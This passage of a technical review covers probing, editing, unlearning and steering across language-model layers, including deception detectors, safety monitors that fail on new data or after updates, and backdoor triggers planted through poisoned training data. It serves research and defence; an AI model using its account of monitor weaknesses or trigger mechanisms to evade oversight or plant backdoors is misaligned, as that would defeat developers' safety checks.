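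Tests on new data give mixed results on how much depth helps probes. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B recognized unfamiliar harmful prompts well in the intermediate layers but classified more of them as safe near the first and last layers. Probes on Qwen2 7B did much worse overall. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes at the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data and much worse on new data. The study's probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

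### Judging what a request is for

Even when researchers choose the best layer for each model, probes can fail to distinguish a dangerous topic from a dangerous purpose. Schwarz trained probes on five models and got an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad data. The chosen layers were about a third to three-quarters of the way up, so these weren't early-layer probes. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in purpose, such as deploying malware and analyzing it during an authorized investigation.

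The AUROC fell to 0.701–0.860. Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher, but a monitor needs a single threshold that works across all topics. The original thresholds caught 94–100% of harmful requests but blocked 69–99% of harmless ones. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with altered refusal behavior, the probe blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. More flexible classifiers on the same activations blocked at most 21% of harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of harmful ones.

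The activations did contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some matched pairs and tested them on others, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all three models. These classifiers read layer 12 or 14, near the middle of each model. However, classifiers that used only the words also reached about 0.95 after training on matched pairs. Language models wrote the pairs, and the harmful and harmless requests evidently still differed in wording. The result shows that better training data can help a probe, but not that the probe has learned to judge purpose.

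### Deception depends on the model's plan

Deception is a poor target for a monitor on the early layers because, unlike the words of a harmful request, a model's plan to deceive someone may not be in the prompt. In an ordinary transformer, a plan that forms in a later layer can reach the early layers only through the text the model writes, where a monitor that reads the text could also find it.

The probe results mostly fit this argument. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes for deception performed close to chance in early layers, best in middle layers and slightly worse in later ones. Accuracy reached 70–80% in models with more than 7 billion parameters and over 90% in versions trained to reason. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports little sign of lying in layers 0–10, a variable signal in layers 10–15 and a much stronger one in layers 15–30. This pattern comes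 from a limited set of prompts, and the paper suggests checking it on thousands more.

Unintended falsehoods are also easier to detect beyond the early layers. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested how well hallucinations could be detected from even-numbered layers. Detection worked best at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.88, and at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, with 0.87. It was generally worse at layers 2–10.

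Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found exceptions in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1 24B on fabricated answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The last two columns show AUROCs for probes that were trained and tested on the same kind of lie and that read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

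| Kind of lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth | Same kind, 20% | Same kind, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a false role, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the shallower layer works better for detecting lies about hazardous subjects, possibly because deeper layers lose surface cues. But the deeper layer still carries a signal. Its probe's AUROC of 0.31 means that it ranked a lie below an honest answer 69% of the time, so reversing its output would give 0.69, slightly better than the early layer's 0.64. The deeper layer also did better when researchers trained the probe on the same kind of lie. The probe failed to transfer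 from fabricated answers to another kind of lie.

In the first row, the prompt tells the model to play a false role. The instruction to deceive is in the text, so an early layer can plausibly contribute by processing it. The perfect scores in the last two columns may also depend on wording, since a model that denies knowing someone's gender uses different words from one that admits knowing it.

A warning of deception can instead come from an earlier step in a task. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) used an agent's activations to predict whether it would later deceive someone. The AUROC was 0.904 even when the researchers left out the last seven steps before the decisive one. The detector may have learned to recognize situations in which the agent tends to lie rather than a plan to deceive, which would still be useful.

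A single deception detector might not exist at any depth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) expects models to produce simpler kinds of deception through separate mechanisms with no shared signal. The paper calls it somewhat reassuring that models at the time needed to write out long reasoning to carry out a complicated plan. This is less reassuring now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning.

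### Reading every layer

A probe that reads all the layers avoids having to choose one. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared one such probe, which they call CC++, with a probe that reads one layer at the last token. CC++ scores every token using all the layers, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. For Qwen2.5 7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the single-layer probe has 3,584.

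Wu and Wei first built six new datasets because publicly available safety datasets were often too easy. On several of those, a single-layer probe was already near its maximum score after 32 labeled examples, and on many the words alone reveal the label. The new datasets are made of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, one harmful request asks which printer can make passable "twenty pound notes", and its harmless partner asks about "stage money".

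They then trained probes on 20 models with up to a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For CC++ probes that judge whether a statement is true in Qwen2.5 models, the lowest error a model can reach is approximately

floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Doubling the size lowers the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the error is approximately

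error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. No number of labels would raise it above about 0.90. Because of the √N, larger models also need fewer labels to approach their limit. The same general laws held for the other tasks and model families, with different constants. After fitting them on smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the error of larger ones to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

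The single-layer probe needed fewer labels to approach its limit, but CC++ overtook it when labels were plentiful. A developer with few labels may therefore do better with a single layer. The laws don't include depth, so they can't be used to choose that layer. An all-layer probe also can't stop early, because it reads the last layer. A compromise is to read several layers and stop at the highest of them. The monitor in *Agent Safety From Within* did this and scored 85.3 out of 100 when it stopped at layer 22, compared with 86.2 at full depth.

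### When the model changes

Companies often update a model after training its monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights with LoRA did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. Across all the updates, probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. Probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them had large drops in 8%.

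Duan tested probes at six layers from 4 to 24 and found that fine-tuning harmed them at most of these depths. Using an early layer may therefore not protect a probe, even though changes to later layers can't affect the vectors it reads. The damage from LoRA on quantized models was worst around the middle layers. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. In a follow-up test, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

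*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found less damage. Across four model families, probes for harmful requests kept similar AUROCs when researchers moved them from a base model to a chat model and to a reasoning model derived from it. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by up to 35°, but the old and new directions still overlapped strongly, with a cosine of at least 0.82. The two studies used different updates, which may explain the different results. Even a probe with a good AUROC may lack a usable threshold. Thresholds set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on independent prompts the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

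### Targets that suit early layers

Early layers are most promising when the monitor is looking for something determined by a few neighboring tokens, or when a rough idea of the topic is enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe at layer 8 separated two harmless collections fairly well, though it wasn't trained to. A topic probe could pass requests about cybersecurity or biology to a more careful monitor. In a model that also answers the requests, a middle-layer probe would take just as little compute and probably be more accurate. The early probe would save compute mainly in a separate monitoring model with its upper layers removed.

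The evidence that early-layer probes can detect fixed trigger phrases is indirect. Three neurons in an early layer of Pythia 1B were enough to single out "social security", so a probe should be able to detect a known phrase at a similar depth. An ordinary text search can find the exact phrase without running a model, but a probe could be more useful when someone disguises the phrase with unusual spelling or spacing, because early layers often rebuild words from unfamiliar pieces. Like Schwarz's probes, it would still have difficulty telling a dangerous use of the phrase from a legitimate one. If an attacker has secretly trained a model to misbehave in response to a particular phrase, the developer also wouldn't have the examples needed to train the probe.

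Failures to join word pieces are the best-supported target for early monitoring, because Busigin and Pinter's probe could predict them at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. A system that detected such a failure there could split the word differently and start again after running only 3 of the model's 32 layers. Before relying on this, developers would need to test the probe on borderline cases and on rare words and names that the tokenizer actually splits.

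## Editing, unlearning and steering at different depths

A monitor can flag a problem but can't fix it, so developers also try to change a model's stored facts or behavior. Suppose a developer wants Pythia 2.8B to stop answering that Michael Jordan played basketball. The developer could change the early MLPs so they no longer add the sport to the vector at his name. Every later layer then receives the altered vector, whatever the question. But the change also affects everything else that uses the same neurons. For example, switching off the neuron that helps Pythia recognize baseball players could also affect how it handles "goalkeeping".

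The other option is to lower the score of "basketball" in the last few layers. This doesn't change the early layers, but the sport stays in the vector at Jordan's name, so the model might still output it when a question is worded differently.

The same tradeoff applies to editing facts, removing knowledge (unlearning) and steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. In each case a developer needs to know whether the change works, whether it still works after the prompt is reworded or the model is trained further, and what else it damages.

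### Rewriting a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which replaces a fact by changing a single MLP. They chose the MLP using causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and added noise to the embeddings of each subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original vector at one token and layer at a time. Restoring it at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs mattered much more than attention outputs.

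An MLP's second matrix, W, turns the neuron activations k into an output vector Wk. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME first averages k over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the building. The edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C records how neuron activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For another name with activations k′, the output moves in the same direction by a fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk of the full change. The edit therefore spills over onto names whose activations resemble those of the Space Needle.

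Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they built for the purpose. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Model | Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
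|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME did far less damage than fine-tuning to what the model recalled about similar subjects. Its edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best at the 18th layer, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

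A ROME edit works in one direction only, so changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's famous landmark. An edited model can also generate false details that fit the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The earlier results showed that tracing and editing matched on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4–9 (counting from 1), the layers that editing methods usually change.

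In GPT-J, the strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked, which is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

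These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may come from the last layer alone. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. Even for erasing a fact, where one would most expect its location to matter, tracing added at most about three percentage points.

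One proposal is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. This makes sense because an edit at almost any depth can add a vector to the residual stream large enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone. After an edit that replaces "Seattle" with "Paris", the model can give "Paris" the higher probability while some of its layers still add information that favors "Seattle".

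Later work has focused on finding good layers directly. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Using one fixed layer per model usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on a set of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 85% in Gemma and the individually chosen layers scored 93%. The good layers were similar across datasets but lay at different depths in different models.

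Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make an answer more likely. They compare the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer and pick the layer where they agree most. On one dataset, this raised editing accuracy from 85% with randomly chosen layers to 99% in GPT-2 XL, and from 82% to 95% in Gemma. It made almost no difference in Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was about 96% either way. In GPT-2 XL and Gemma, editing at the better layers did about two percentage points more damage to unrelated facts.

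Even well-placed edits don't spread reliably to related questions. On the same dataset, the three edited models scored only 48–60% on portability, a test of whether they can use the new fact in further reasoning. This may be partly due to the difficulty with two-step questions. If a model doesn't work out that a question is about the Space Needle until layer 12, an edit to an MLP at layer 6 comes too early to affect the lookup that follows.

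ROME edits are also easy to find. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edit's simple mathematical form leaves a pattern in the edited weight matrix that can identify the layer. That helps someone check a model for tampering, but it would equally help someone undo a legitimate correction.

### Removing knowledge at the lookup stage

Unlearning is harder than editing because the old answer has to become unavailable, even to someone who retrains the model. An ordinary model also has no separate memory table that a developer could switch off.

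Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether it helps to target the layers that look facts up instead of those that extract the answer. They used Gemma 7B (28 layers), Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). Following Nanda and colleagues' study of athletes, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer. Probe accuracy rose quickly in layers 2–7 of Gemma 7B and 2–8 of the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, mostly selected later components that extract the answer.

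The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected components. In one task, the models had to forget, for every basketball player, that the player's sport is basketball. The table shows accuracy on the facts to be forgotten, both in the original format and as multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU exam questions.

| Components trained | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
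|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the forgotten answer in the original format but chose it 77% of the time when it appeared as an option. A late change would be expected to fail this way because it blocks one route to the answer and leaves the fact in place. Training the lookup MLPs avoided most of the problem, but so did training the whole model.

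To test whether the knowledge was gone, Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they associated with 16 or 64 athletes, retrained them on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. There are only three sports, so guessing would get about a third right, and the 20% figure is therefore consistent with the knowledge being gone.

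However, this isn't strong evidence for targeting the lookup stage in particular, because training the whole model, all the MLPs or even randomly chosen components gave results competitive with training the lookup MLPs. The experiment shows more clearly that the extraction layers are a bad target than that the lookup layers are the best one. The same test on CounterFact was uninformative because none of the edited models recovered more than 7% of the facts.

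Probes supported the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, the original sport could still be decoded from early layers almost perfectly. This is partly inevitable because those edits mostly changed later layers, but it also means the original sport remains available to any later component that can use it.

### Newer evidence on unlearning and depth

Two newer studies favor later layers. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, argue that the right layer differs from one answer to the next. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B on facts about invented authors and another on the same data with 5% of the facts left out. While the second model answered questions about the missing facts, they replaced its vector at the last token with the first model's vector from the same layer. The second model's accuracy at predicting the answer's next token rose from 61% to 100%.

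The transplant is bound to work in the top layers, where the transplanted vector goes almost straight to the output. The more useful finding is that the lowest layer at which the transplant worked, and kept working in the layers above, varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude that the layers below this boundary form the answer and the layers above it only convert that answer into a prediction.

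The TULIP method uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary for each token, then trains the model so that the vector there no longer points toward the answer. In tests that shifted the target layer, later layers could recover the answer if the intervention came too early, and training disturbed layers that the model needs for other text if it came too late.

On the invented authors, TULIP scored 0.89 for forgetting, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative. The score is the p-value from a test comparing the model with one that never saw the facts, so a high value means little detectable difference between the two. Rewording the questions lowered the score only to 0.81, but storing the weights with 4 bits each lowered it to 0.30, so the change did not survive heavy compression.

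Unlearning was less complete for hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr 7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU barely changed. On biological hazards, accuracy fell only from 64.7% to 37.0%, and MMLU dropped by about six percentage points.

When Kim and colleagues used one fixed layer for every answer, forgetting worked best near the second-to-last layer. This does not necessarily contradict the case for early lookup layers, because the two studies use "layer" differently. Guo and colleagues restricted which weights could change. TULIP measures its target at one layer, and training then adjusts the weights of every layer up to that point, so a late target still allows changes to the early MLPs.

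The other study, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), trains a model to resist small disturbances at a chosen layer. Applying this at layer 23 or 32 left less knowledge for retraining to recover than applying it at earlier layers. Applying it at early layers also risked lowering general performance, which the paper attributes to those layers' effect on many later activations.

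Robustness also depends on what changes within a layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) modified the minor components of a model's vectors, which account for little of the variation among those vectors. Adding this step to existing methods consistently reduced how much hazardous knowledge the models regained through retraining.

Unlearning is not yet dependable at any depth. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites one analysis which found that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it, much as ordinary safety training does. Another study in the survey found that words from the forgotten material can act like triggers, worsening a model's answers to harmless questions that contain them.

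### Choosing a layer to steer

Steering leaves the weights alone. In the most common method, researchers average the difference between activations on examples that show a behavior and examples that show its opposite. They then add a multiple of this vector v to the residual stream:

new h = h + αv

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how large the steering strength α can be before the model loses other abilities. The study tested seven behaviors, including refusal and flattery, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering changed behavior most at layers 35–52% of the way through the first three models and 63–70% of the way through Qwen.

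At each chosen layer, Raj looked for the value of α that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested these settings on new data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of them still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to 5 points helped little more.

The low figure at 1 point may be due as much to the test as to steering. To pass, even a pessimistic estimate of the loss had to stay within the limit. If steering changed whether 5% of 1,500 answers were correct, equally often in each direction, the true loss would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would still include losses of up to about 1.1 points, which is over the limit.

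Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the effects didn't always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free writing. Raj also chose each layer for its effect on behavior before measuring any damage, so the study can't show whether another layer would have given a slightly weaker effect with much less damage.

Steering at a middle layer by default can fail even when another layer would work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to score how directly each layer's vectors express a concept. Across five models and 24 pairs of concepts, the scores predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86–0.91, but predicted the best layer less consistently (0.63–0.92). In a demonstration on Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, steering at the recommended layer redirected the model's text from one name to another,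 while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

This result is more encouraging than Hase and colleagues' test of causal tracing. One likely reason is that Billa's measure is closer to the intervention, since the measure and the intervention both depend on whether a direction in the residual stream can change the output. Causal tracing shows where a fact is available, which is weak evidence about which weights can override it.

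Steering too late causes a different problem, because the residual stream is much larger near the output and a vector of a given length changes it proportionally less. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered sparse features in Gemma 2. At layer 24 of the 26-layer model (92% of depth), hardly any features could be steered. At layer 36 of the 42-layer model (86%), most features needed stronger steering than the researchers had tried.

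Steering can also work differently in early and late layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector at each layer to improve reasoning, then traced an early vector's effect through the model. In the later layers, the change it caused was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. An early vector evidently triggers other computations instead of simply reproducing the later vectors, so its side effects are harder to predict from the vector alone.

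### Steering late MLPs against harmful answers

In April 2026, a study proposed late MLPs as the place to prevent harmful answers. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. They paired requests such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" with harmless versions that asked for a book. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved toward those of the harmless run:

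effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

The effect was near zero in the middle layers, rose in the late layers and turned negative in the last layer. MLPs accounted for most of it, and attention outputs had almost no effect outside the first and last layers. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers detect harm and late MLPs produce the harmful answer.

The measure doesn't isolate harmful answers, though. A chat model usually refuses to explain bombs and agrees to write about books, so moving toward the harmless run can mean moving from refusal to compliance. Late MLPs would then score highly because they write the refusal, as Weng and colleagues found. In the bomb example, the most likely token was "calor" before the patch and "shelter" after patching some of the late layers, and neither is a plausible start to a refusal or a tutorial.

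Ganguli and Moraffah then steered the three layers with the largest effects toward harmless activations. They call this a potent defense, but it improved results by only about 4%, as judged by a language model. They don't compare it with steering early or middle layers, so the result shows that late steering can help a little but doesn't establish that late layers are the best place to steer. Orgad and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B point instead to the lower half of the model.

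Steering at any depth works only while someone adds the vector, and anyone who can run the model's weights can leave it out. Developers who want refusals to survive fine-tuning have to protect the weights themselves, for instance by freezing the middle layers that refusal depends on.

### Repairing implanted triggers

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can train it to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. Early layers detect short phrases, so they are a natural place to look for the mechanism. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked there in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and in three-layer toy models. For GPT-2 Medium, they altered 3% of the training passages by inserting a phrase such as "albert and james" and replacing a later sentence with a toxic one. The toy models learned to switch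 from positive to negative words after a trigger word.

In the toy models, replacing the output of any one MLP with its average stopped the trigger from working. The logit lens showed the largest shift toward negative words at the first MLP and another shift at the third. Replacing the first attention output also stopped the trigger, but only by making the text incoherent. Activation patching was inconclusive. The distinction between early and late layers means little in a three-layer model, especially when the last layer is involved.

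Another test shows that the toy models learn the trigger mainly through their MLPs, but not only through them. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs during training on the poisoned data, the models still learned a weak version of the behavior. They took 50% longer to learn it and produced 60% fewer negative words among their top predictions.

For the repair, they replaced an MLP with a much simpler function. They found the main directions a_1, a_2 and so on in the MLP's outputs and kept only a few of them:

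replacement(h) = s_1 (a_1 · h) a_1 + s_2 (a_2 · h) a_2 + ...

Changing the scaling factors s_1, s_2 and so on strengthens or weakens the trigger's effect. Lamparth and Reuel report using such replacements to remove, insert and modify triggers. They also found that restricting individual modules during fine-tuning on suspect data made larger models harder to compromise.

The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the trigger must appear in the data used to find the directions. The replacement also discards most of what the MLP does. In a general-purpose model, an early MLP helps join word pieces and look up names, so replacing it with a few directions could do more harm than the trigger.

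Triggers don't always depend on early MLPs, either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, pretrained on data containing trigger phrases that make them switch languages. They used activation patching to find the ten attention heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads were in both groups, based on the reported overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43.

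Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenses could use this overlap, since developers would know which existing components to watch. However, the overlap would also make removal riskier, because deleting the shared heads might disable the trigger but could also impair the model's ability to answer in the right language.
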